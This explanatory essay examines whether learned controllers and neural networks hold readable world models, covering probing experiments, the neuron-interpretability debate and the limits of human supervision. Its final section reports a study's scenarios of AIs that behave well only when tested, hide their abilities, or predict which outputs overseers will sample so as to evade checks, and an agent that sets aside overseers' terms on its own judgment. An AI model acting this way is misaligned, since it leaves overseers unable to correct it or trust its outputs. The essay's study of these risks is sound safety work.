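The agent cannot influence how many bursts succeed, so only its first action matters, and that action indicates which result is likelier. The experimenter repeats the question for different values of k. If the true probability is 0.35, an ideal agent leaves the pump off when k is 6 or less and turns it on when k is 7 or more. This puts the probability between about 6/20 and 7/20. In Cifuentes's version of this example with δ = 0.2, the change can come one value of k earlier or later. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives a complete model of the environment.

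The error bound is loose relative to the probability of rare events, which is a drawback for safety. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.075 for an event with probability 0.5. For an event with probability 0.01, the bound is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent need not learn some rare transitions. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while its policy treats a valve failure with probability 0.01 as impossible.

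Greater depth reduces the error even for an agent that often fails. The bound is the same for δ = 0.9 at a depth of 901 as for δ = 0.1 at a depth of 101. But the theorem gives no useful bound for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract information about the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next step.

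They also tested the extraction on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more experience could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The average error was low even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. That assumption may therefore be stricter than necessary, at least in an environment this small.

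Cifuentes extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below 1/2. An agent with δ = 1/2 could toss a coin for its first action and reveal nothing. The theorem also extends to agents that cannot fully observe the state, but only if the goals refer to the real states. For the tank, the goal would have to be "keep the water at 50" rather than "keep the sensor reading at 50", because an agent may be optimal for goals about its observations without knowing the underlying environment.

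A learned controller for the tank would probably not meet the theorem's conditions. If it was trained only to hold the level at 50 centimetres, it accepts no other goals, so an experimenter cannot test it with the range of goals that the extraction needs. The theorem also assumes that the environment never changes, so it does not cover a tank that springs a leak. Richens and colleagues say they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

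### Three kinds of evidence

Experiments on trained networks can provide evidence for three separate claims:

- **Decoding:** people can recover information about the process from the network's internal activity.
- **Use:** the network relies on that information when it chooses its output.
- **Correctness in new conditions:** the information remains accurate in situations that the training did not cover.

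A controller's internal activity can contain information that the controller doesn't use, and predictions based on the information it does use can still be wrong. For example, it might be possible to read the time of day from a tank controller's internal activity even though the time has no effect on the pump. Or the controller might use the time to predict the morning demand, but predict it incorrectly on a public holiday.

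The term "world model" can make these claims unclear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers apply it to models that predict how an environment will change, video generators and learned simulators, among others. Some researchers also use it for a representation of the current state alone, which is only part of a process model.

Much of the evidence comes from games and simulations, because researchers can check a network's model for accuracy only if they know the true state and the rules by which it changes. Nobody has a complete record of these for a robot in a busy warehouse or a language-model agent working on the web.

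### Board games and planning

In the early 2020s, researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on lists of moves from Othello games. The networks had to predict the next move and were never given the board. Researchers then decoded the position of the pieces from a network's internal activity using a probe, a simple function trained to predict a known quantity from that activity. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) reports that one group argued in 2023 that the representations found by linear probes affect what the network does, but another found in 2024 that the network's model of the game was fragmented. Similar experiments with chess led researchers to argue that networks had learned models consistent with the real game.

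Probe results also depend on what researchers look for. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that Othello probes gave different results depending on whether researchers described the board by colour or by whose turn it was. They add that if a probe can recover several descriptions of the state, it cannot show which one the network uses.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also tested whether a network used the information their probes found in it. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was model-free, meaning its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the environment. It learned by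 trial and error over 250 million steps.

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The smallest probes had only 160 parameters, so they were probably too simple to compute the answers themselves. They did far better than probes given only the board, and their combined predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the predictions became more accurate, as one would expect if the agent was using the time to improve a plan.

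The team then built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. They altered the network's activity along directions the probes had learned, to make it represent a plan to take the long route. An attempt succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size with vectors from untrained probes. The table shows the success rates for each of the network's three layers.

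| Layer | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the agent uses its internal model, especially of its own route. Richens and colleagues warn that such experiments risk circular reasoning, because expecting an agent to respond sensibly to a change in its internal model already assumes that it has one. The objection seems weaker here, because the agent could have ignored the changes or failed the level, as it usually did when the vectors came from untrained probes.

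There is less evidence that the plans remain correct in new conditions. Bush and colleagues show the agent planning in levels with extra boxes and in levels where walls appear or disappear. But these are selected examples from a small puzzle whose rules stay the same, and the researchers say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Good predictions from incoherent models

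A network can predict well even if its model of the process makes no sense. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a network on turn-by-turn directions from 12.6 million New York taxi rides (*Large Language Models*, 2024). The network predicted the next turn with high accuracy, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from its predictions looked nothing like Manhattan. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that some of the streets had physically impossible orientations.

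In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain how a network can pass ordinary tests and still have an incoherent world model. They based new tests on a theorem from formal language theory. In navigation, for example, two routes ending at the same corner should allow the same continuations, and routes ending at different corners should differ in at least one. A network can get nearly every next turn right and still violate this. In navigation, game playing and logic puzzles, the networks did well on existing tests but much worse on the new ones. The researchers also found that the incoherence could make a network fail at a slightly different task.

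The 2025 experiments by Vafa and colleagues used planetary orbits, for which the correct model is Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. It predicted the planets' positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean no error.

The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The network's answers implied a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One depended only on a single mass and left out distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true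 masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

In a simpler experiment, an agent moved left, moved right or stayed put on a line of five positions. Networks saw only the list of moves and had to predict a legal next one. A transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that updates a memory at each step, both did this every time. The researchers then trained each network further on small sets of arbitrary labels for the positions and tested how it extended them. A network that tracked position would give the same label to any two lists of moves that ended in the same place, and would usually give different labels to lists that ended in different places. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 for the first ability and 0.68 for the second, while the LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Different types of network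 can therefore predict moves equally well but differ in how much they rely on position when extending the labels.

In Othello, the networks tended to group different boards that allowed the same legal moves. A network trained to reconstruct the board often got pieces wrong while still getting the set of legal moves right. Such a model is good enough for choosing a legal move, but not for judging which player has more pieces. Networks that tracked the board better also learned tasks like that one more successfully.

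A tank controller could take the same shortcut. Suppose the pump should run at full speed both when the level is slightly low and demand is rising, and when the level is very low and demand is steady. A controller trained only to choose the pump speed does not need to distinguish these two states, so it could control the pump perfectly and still be unable to predict how soon the tank will run dry.

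The orbit and Othello results mostly measure how a network learns a new task when trained further, which limits what they show about controllers. Vafa and colleagues say that this is a different question from what a fixed network does. A controller whose weights no longer change might track the true state for its original job, even if further training does not bring that knowledge out. Accurate forecasts also do not always require the deeper law. Kepler predicted the positions of planets very accurately before Newton explained the forces. The orbit network's model may likewise be sound for predicting positions but not for calculating forces.

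### Why good performance is not enough

These experiments do not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that are competent at a wide range of goals. The taxi network lacked that competence, since it was good at one task and fragile when the task changed. If an agent could plan any journey across the city, including ones with unusual detours, that would be much stronger evidence that it had an accurate map. But confirming this competence requires testing the agent on a wide range of goals, and an ordinary record of good performance usually covers only a few.

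A supervisor therefore has to establish separately, for each controller, that its model is sound for the decisions that rest on it and the conditions in which the controller will work. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* notes that there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a language model has a world model, and that different tests can lead to different conclusions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* warns that probes can wrongly suggest that a model is sound, and instead tests networks with adversarial sequences, inputs chosen to expose errors.

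If a learned controller has held the tank at 50 centimetres for a year, its model was good enough for that year's demand. If no pipe burst during the year, the record does not show whether the controller would correctly predict the effects of a burst. Engineers could simulate one and compare the controller's actions with what the tank needs, but they would first have to think of a burst pipe as a case to test.

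## How an accurate model can be unreadable

Suppose engineers simulate every fault they can think of, including the burst pipe, and the learned controller handles them all. They would have good reason to believe that its process model is sound, meaning that it matches the process well. But they might still be unable to read the model, that is, to tell what its contents stand for. The tank observer that omitted the leak had a readable model that was wrong. A small change to an ordinary controller produces a model that is accurate but unreadable.

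### The same controller in other coordinates

A controller with no outside instruction might estimate the state with an observer and act on the estimate x̂ by the rule u = −K x̂. It could store z = T x̂ instead of x̂, where T is any invertible square matrix. Each number in z is then a mixture of the numbers in x̂, but the mixing loses no information, because x̂ = T⁻¹z.

To get the equations for z, multiply the observer's equation by T and write T⁻¹z wherever x̂ appears:

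z(k+1) = TAT⁻¹ z(k) + TB u(k) + TL[y(k) − CT⁻¹ z(k)]

u(k) = −KT⁻¹ z(k)

The new controller has the same form as the old one, with TAT⁻¹ in place of A, TB in place of B, CT⁻¹ in place of C, TL in place of L and KT⁻¹ in place of K. Its command is

−KT⁻¹z = −KT⁻¹T x̂ = −K x̂

which is the original command. If the two controllers start from matching estimates and receive the same measurements, they act identically at every step. Their estimates are also equally good. If e(k) is the error in x̂, the error in z is T e(k), and the two die out at the same rate.

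A supervisor cannot discover T by watching the controller for longer, since every choice of T leads to the same behaviour.

For a concrete case, take a cart on a track. Its state is its position in metres and its velocity in metres per second, and the controller stores their sum and their difference:

z = (position + velocity, position − velocity)

The rows of T are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The cart must not go past 4 metres. A supervisor who does not know about T mistakes the first stored number for the cart's position.

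| True position and velocity | Stored numbers | Position the supervisor reads | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | (5, −1) | 5 | False alarm |
| (5, −3) | (2, 8) | 2 | Missed breach |

The controller makes no mistake in either case. If K is (1, 2), the original controller computes −(position + 2 × velocity), and the new one computes −(1.5 × first number − 0.5 × second number). Both give −8 in the first state and 1 in the second.

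The model's equations for the cart's motion also become harder to recognise. When nothing pushes the cart, its position grows by its velocity each second and its velocity stays the same. Few engineers would recognise this motion in the new coordinates, where the first number becomes 1.5 times itself minus half the second, and the second becomes the average of the two.

The first stored number is where the cart will be in one second if its velocity does not change, and the second is where it was one second ago. A supervisor who knew this would treat the 5 as a useful warning about the next second instead of a breach that has already happened.

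Finding the translation takes very little data here. Suppose someone measures the cart's true position and velocity at two moments when the estimate is accurate, and notes the stored numbers. If the first stored number is a × position + b × velocity, then

2a + 3b = 5

5a − 3b = 2

Adding the equations gives 7a = 7, so a and b are both 1. The same steps for the second stored number give 1 and −1, which completes T. The two states must be independent, meaning neither is a multiple of the other. The states (2, 3) and (4, 6) would not work, because they give the same equation twice. For a state with n variables, n independent labelled states are enough if the measurements are exact.

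### Why a trained network is harder to translate

The cart example is easy to interpret because its code is linear, it has only two variables, people already have words for both, and T never changes. A trained network may have none of these properties.

Some networks store numbers in nonlinear codes. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) traces addition in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer, which form groups with different "Fourier periods". In a code with a period of 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 look alike, as a clock's hands look the same at seven in the morning and seven in the evening. If a tank controller stored the water level this way, fitting a straight line to two labelled readings would give meaningless values. But someone who knew to look for a circle could read off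 the last digit and get the other digits from groups with longer periods.

A better translation can therefore handle some nonlinear codes. According to a post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's venue for interpretability research, most existing methods could adapt to concepts that take up more than one dimension, as a circle does. If representations were not mathematically linear at all, researchers would have to start again.

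Large networks also use many numbers at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. More labelled data might help translate that many numbers, but nobody could follow 286,000 correctly labelled values while deciding whether to stop a pump. People would need a summary, and a good summary may require a new concept. For example, the concept of pressure lets an engineer reason about a gas without following its molecules.

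A network may also track something people have no word for. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". No ordinary word covers that set, but its history makes it easy to understand. A tank controller that predicts demand from a pattern no engineer has noticed would be harder to understand. Labelled examples cannot reveal such a variable, because someone must recognise it to label it. People would first have to learn a new concept, perhaps by studying when the variable changes and what the controller does in response.

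Asking the network to name its own variables would only partly help. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) presents evidence that language models can report on a privileged set of internal representations, which sits on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

Finally, further training can change the code. Suppose it changes the cart controller's first number to position + 2 × velocity, and adjusts the other matrices so that every command stays the same. In the state (5, −3), the controller now stores (−1, 8). The old translation averages these to get a position of 3.5 metres, so the supervisor again misses the breach, this time with a translation that used to be correct. New labelled states would fix this if somebody knew that the old translation no longer worked.

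In language models, at least some of the code seems to survive further training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions and found that fine-tuning reuses functions from the earlier training. They also tested methods of "unlearning", further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead. A change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the underlying model has changed.

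### The dispute over neurons

How much translation a network needs depends on what its individual neurons represent. A neuron in a transformer computes a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed pattern by that number and adds the result to the information that later layers receive. If each neuron represented one familiar thing, its activation would be about as easy to read as the water level in the tank's observer.

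The standard view is that neurons are more like the cart's stored numbers. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, because many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. One neuron in the image model Inception v1 responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a different, overlapping combination of neurons. This is harder to undo than the cart's mixing, because a linear map from many concepts to fewer neurons has no inverse. People can untangle the combinations only if few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore trained additional models, such as sparse autoencoders, to describe a network's activity using a larger set of "features", only a few of which are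 active at any time. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the need to look beyond single neurons as the consensus.

Several groups challenged this view in 2026. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) showed that a description of a model's computation in terms of neurons can be as sparse as one in terms of sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further and argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. On his account, most neurons that look polysemantic started with one concept and grew to cover related ones, as the "iy" neuron did.

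Cammarata's best-known figure comes from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which treat each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" because the two often have different functions. About 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata also retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and reports that at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

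The 90% figure is a rough estimate that depends, as Cammarata acknowledges, on how many weak activations the auditor counts and what the auditor regards as one thing. A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in these sub-networks raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the passages were compared with random text, which makes the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

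Two researchers at Anthropic changed the question from what makes a neuron fire to what it contributes. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, read the concepts in each neuron's output, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that:

- A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
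- A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One language-model neuron fires both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but in both cases it makes the model more likely to produce the word "John". Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to count a neuron's inputs or its effects. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs over millions of texts and still make only one contribution at a time.

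How easy a neuron is to interpret also depends on how strongly it activates. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are models trained to imitate a layer's computation using few active features. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at their strongest activations, but noticeably harder over their full range. When the language model Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three polysemantic neurons in one layer and no dedicated "red" neuron.

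The features a transcoder learns can depend on its random starting values. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on the same layer, differing only in those values. Even with about a million features each, a pair shared only about 22,000. At most of the transcoder sizes, more than half of the shared features closely matched single neurons. A feature that appears in only one transcoder of a pair may reflect how that transcoder was trained more than the network it imitates.

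Other research gives reason for caution about neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image network, the directions along which activity varies most gave fuller and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Cammarata's claims about modern networks may still hold, since Cammarata blames older architectures for much of the mess. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) raise a more general worry in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Common interpretability methods, they point out, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

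On balance, the 2026 results make it hard to argue that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures, at least when they are strongly active. They give less support to the claim that networks are already clean. Tigges and colleagues' sparsity measurement leaves out a sub-network that processes every token. By inneratom-ai's count, including that sub-network raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among its sub-networks. A separate test of the 90% figure is planned but has not yet appeared.

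### From readable parts to a readable process model

Even if Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, a supervisor would have only a list of labelled parts, without the relationships and rules of change that a process model also needs. Suppose engineers learned that one neuron in the tank's controller responds to levels above 48 centimetres, another to early mornings and a third to a pump that has run for a long time. They still would not know what level the controller predicts in an hour if the pump stops now, so they could not judge its decision to stop the pump.

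Shilov and colleagues measured how far researchers can get in putting the parts together. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for small groups of neurons that work together, using 10 million passages of text, and tested the groups on another 10 million. To explain a layer's contribution to a prediction, a group had to pass three tests:

- Switching off the group changes the prediction substantially.
- Switching off the whole layer, except for a few neurons that are almost always active, also changes it substantially.
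- Keeping the group and those few neurons, while switching off the rest of the layer, largely preserves it.

One group of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured changes in prediction by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. Switching off the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only those six and four others that are almost always active, out of 86,016 neurons in the six layers, gave 0.053. In a follow-up test, removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so an engineer who tested them one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

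Such clear explanations were uncommon. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one of the model's 32 layers for 10.3% of the test passages, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained at least four layers for 8.7% and at least twelve for 3.3%. The true figures may be higher, since the method looks only at the last position in each passage and can miss some groups.

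The behaviours the groups explained also have little to do with modelling a process. An AI model classified 42.3% of the groups as dealing with common phrases, 19.5% as making particular words less likely, and only 3.7% as dealing with retrieval and computation, the category closest to what a controller needs to track a tank. Predicting text from encyclopaedias and educational websites may seldom require tracking a physical process, so a controller trained on a plant could look different.

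A supervisor also needs the explanation to hold in unusual conditions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the Goodfire work, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the value of an explanation lies in predicting what a network will do in novel situations. One proposed test is to give a language model observations from a randomly generated process, ask it to predict the next one, and check whether the neuron descriptions still hold. This task would be much closer to a controller's job than predicting ordinary text is, because the model would have to infer the state of an unfamiliar process and how it changes.

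The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to fully understand networks through their parts to work likely to help with safety within 18 months.

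## How supervision fails when the model is not shared

For now, people have to supervise learned controllers whose process models they cannot read. If the tank's controller stops the pump when the level is at 45 centimetres, 5 below the target, and does not restart it, the supervisor can wait, start the pump by hand or switch the controller off.

An opaque process model makes every step of supervision harder. In each cycle of the upper loop, which contains both the tank and its controller, the supervisor interprets the feedback, predicts the controller's next action, decides whether to intervene, and tries to predict the effect of intervening. The supervisor then updates the user model, the simplified picture of how the controller behaves.

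### The supervisor's loop

The feedback in this case is a water level of 45 centimetres and a stopped pump. With a conventional controller, the supervisor could look up the estimated state. The estimate might include water still in a long pipe that will raise the level by 5 centimetres, in which case stopping the pump was correct. Or it might put the current level at 50 centimetres because a sensor has failed, in which case stopping the pump was a mistake. With an opaque controller, the supervisor can't look up the estimate, and the feedback fits both explanations. A second gauge could check the sensor, but not the controller's prediction of demand.

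The supervisor can predict the next action only from the user model. After months of watching, the supervisor may have a model with just one rule, that the pump runs whenever the level is below 50. If the pump stops at 45, it breaks that rule. Degani and Heymann call this a blocking state. The supervisor then has no basis for predicting whether the pump will restart at 44, at 40 or not at all.

Whether a supervisor should intervene depends on how likely the controller is to be wrong, and on how much harm would result from overruling it when it is right or trusting it when it is wrong. The supervisor may have a good idea of the harm from each mistake, but the chance that the controller is wrong is harder to estimate without knowing why it acted.

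Intervening can also have delayed effects, even with a very simple controller. The integral controller described earlier sets the pump by the rule u = 0.5(50 − x) + w, where x is the level and w grows by 0.1(50 − x) at every step. People draw 1 centimetre per step, so w has settled at 1. The supervisor then takes over the pump and holds the level at 45 for ten steps. If w keeps accumulating, it rises by 0.5 per step and reaches 6. When the supervisor hands control back, the controller commands 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 centimetres, and the level jumps from 45 to 52.5 in a single step.

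Engineers call this windup, and they can prevent it by freezing or resetting w while a person has control. A learned controller may have something like w in its internal activity, but nobody knows where it is, what it will do after an intervention, or how to reset it.

Updating the user model requires seeing how the controller's decisions turn out, and intervening often prevents this. If the supervisor restarts the pump at 45, nobody learns whether the level would have recovered without help. If the supervisor waits and the level recovers, the controller may have predicted demand correctly or been lucky, so the supervisor cannot tell from this one outcome when to expect the next surprise.

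### The cost of vetoing surprises

A cautious supervisor might simply veto every surprising action. Suppose a controller makes 1,000 decisions and 50 of them surprise the supervisor. Of these, 40 are right and 10 are wrong, but the supervisor cannot tell them apart. Let W be the cost of letting a wrong action through and R the cost of blocking a right one. Vetoing all 50 avoids a cost of 10W and adds a cost of 40R, so it pays only if

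10W > 40R, or W > 4R

Vetoing everything is therefore sensible only if a wrong action does more than four times as much harm as blocking a right one. This is the case if a wrong action would flood a building and a veto means a few minutes of low water. If the two harms are similar, the supervisor should let all 50 through.

Suppose that a new housing estate changes the demand for water, and 25 of the 50 surprising actions become wrong. Vetoing all 50 is now better than allowing them whenever W is greater than R. If W is twice R, vetoing every surprising action used to increase total losses over 1,000 decisions by 20R, but now it reduces them by 25R. The supervisor still sees 50 surprising actions, so it can't detect the change from the count.

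The supervisor could detect the change from the results of the controller's actions, but only by letting some of those actions happen. Of ten surprising actions chosen at random, the supervisor should expect two to be wrong before the change and five after it. In so small a sample, chance could easily hide the difference, and every wrong action does real damage. A supervisor who vetoes everything avoids the damage but can't learn how often the controller is wrong.

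A veto on surprises also does not catch errors among the other 950 decisions. If the supervisor and the controller make the same mistake, the wrong action looks normal to the supervisor. At Moerdijk, adding heat surprised nobody because nearly everyone believed the chemicals would not react.

If the model were readable, the supervisor could look at the reasons for each of the 50 actions and veto only the wrong ones. Otherwise, the supervisor can still try to judge each action without knowing the reasons for it.

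### Whether people override the right decisions

Researchers have tested this kind of judgement mostly with AI systems that give advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, defines success as being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Someone who follows every recommendation of an accurate system gets good results but does not meet this definition.

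*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by people diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos, checking news headlines and doing similar tasks. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person, the person adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected its answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

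The second figure sounds reassuring, but people mostly kept their own answers whether the AI was right or wrong. Berger and colleagues separate general reluctance to take advice from the ability to discriminate, which they measure with a quantity from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the rate at which people follow correct advice, F is the rate at which they follow incorrect advice, and z converts each rate into a position on a normal curve. A person who cannot tell correct advice from incorrect advice has a d′ of 0. One who follows 90% of correct advice and 10% of incorrect advice has a d′ of about 2.6. With H at 34% and F at 20%, d′ is only about 0.43.

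If the supervisor in the veto example judged surprises at these rates, they would block 8 of the 10 wrong actions and about 26 of the 40 right ones. This is worthwhile if W is more than 3.3 times R, a small improvement on the factor of 4 for vetoing all 50. If W is more than 6.8 times R, the supervisor would do better to veto them all. In another experiment, *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people were more willing to switch to the AI's answer. They rejected its suggestion in half of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and accepted it in a third of those where it was wrong and they were right. At those rates, the supervisor's judgment is worth using over no vetoes if W is more than 3 times R.

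More information about the AI's reasoning does not necessarily help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person judged 16 cars with advice from a language model that was right for 75% of the cars in the pool. They overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials (correct advice in 20.8%, incorrect advice in 9.7%), so about two in three overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Between 61.8% and 66.9% of their decisions were correct, depending on what they saw besides the advice, so they would have done better by always agreeing with the AI.

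Some participants also saw what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone, which is a little like seeing inside the controller. Seeing these partial assessments raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of incorrect advice that they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. When the two partial assessments agreed, people took this as a sign that the advice was right, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement did not predict accuracy.

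Knowledge of the subject offers some protection against an AI's wrong suggestions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with lay participants on decisions about tutoring. Wrong suggestions from an AI led people to wrong decisions, but the tutors generally followed them less often than the lay participants did. When the AI gave written reasoning without highlighting the relevant text, however, the two groups did not differ significantly.

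Berger and colleagues also tested a method that does not ask people to judge advice. One person and the AI decide independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. It works when people can solve the problem by themselves. In a task of detecting fake hotel reviews, people without help were right only 51.1% of the time, and some forms of explained advice gave better results than this method. A supervisor who lacks the variables that an opaque controller uses may be in a similar position, and a second supervisor who also lacks them would not help much.

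All of these experiments involved single judgements with a known right answer, and participants could examine the evidence themselves. Supervising a controller is probably harder, because the supervisor has to judge predictions, often quickly, and each decision affects the next. But a supervisor who works with one controller for years may learn more about its weaknesses than a volunteer can in 16 trials.

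### When a correction makes things worse

When a supervisor corrects a controller, the controller usually keeps running, so the result also depends on how it responds, whereas a person who rejects advice makes the decision alone. The framework in the STPA study by Barrett and colleagues covers human controllers and excludes automated AI controllers, so the study applies to the supervisor's loop but not to the learned controller's.

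The study describes six scenarios in which the human's process model is wrong about the AI:

- The training rewarded a slightly different objective from the one the human intended, and the tests did not reveal the difference.
- The AI learned to pursue a different goal from the one that the training rewarded.
- The AI recognises when people are testing it and behaves well only then.
- The AI is more capable than the human thinks, perhaps because it hid its abilities during testing.
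- The AI is less capable than the human thinks, and the human relies on it for work that it cannot do.
- Conditions have changed since training, and the AI behaves in new ways that the monitoring does not detect.

Each of these is a mistake about the AI's goals, abilities or behaviour. The study separately lists an AI that ignores a command because obeying would be unsafe, and places this case among problems that arise in the controlled process. This AI is aligned, in that it pursues the objectives people intended, and it understands the situation better than its supervisor. Its refusal looks like disobedience, and a supervisor who forces the command through creates the hazard that the refusal would have prevented.

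Barrett and colleagues describe a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag any that suggest a bomb plot. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged chats, and they can give the agent terms that should lead to a flag. Over time, the agent finds patterns that indicate a plot better than the overseers' terms do, and it bases its flags on those patterns instead. The overseers find unflagged chats that contain their terms and order the agent to flag them, which makes the agent worse at finding plots.

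An unflagged chat containing a listed term also fits other scenarios in the study. The agent may have learned that flagging the term would produce more false alarms than the human analysts could handle. Or it may be putting the suspects' privacy ahead of finding plots, because its training gave privacy a high value. Depending on the reason, the overseers might need to revise the list of terms, hire more analysts or retrain the agent, but they cannot tell which from the sample.

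Even a correction the agent obeys can have unexpected results. In one scenario, adding a single keyword causes the agent to change its whole approach and become less accurate overall. Sampling can also mislead the overseers if the agent can predict which chats they will check and behaves well only in those. The one source of evidence that does not depend on understanding the agent is a comparison of its flags with plots the overseers learn about in other ways. But bomb plots are rare, so this evidence accumulates slowly, and each missed plot might kill people.

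The example shows how a correction could backfire, but the study has no data on how often this happens. An aligned AI with a better model than its supervisor may be much rarer than an AI that is wrong. In the veto example, the best policy depended on the ratio of the two.

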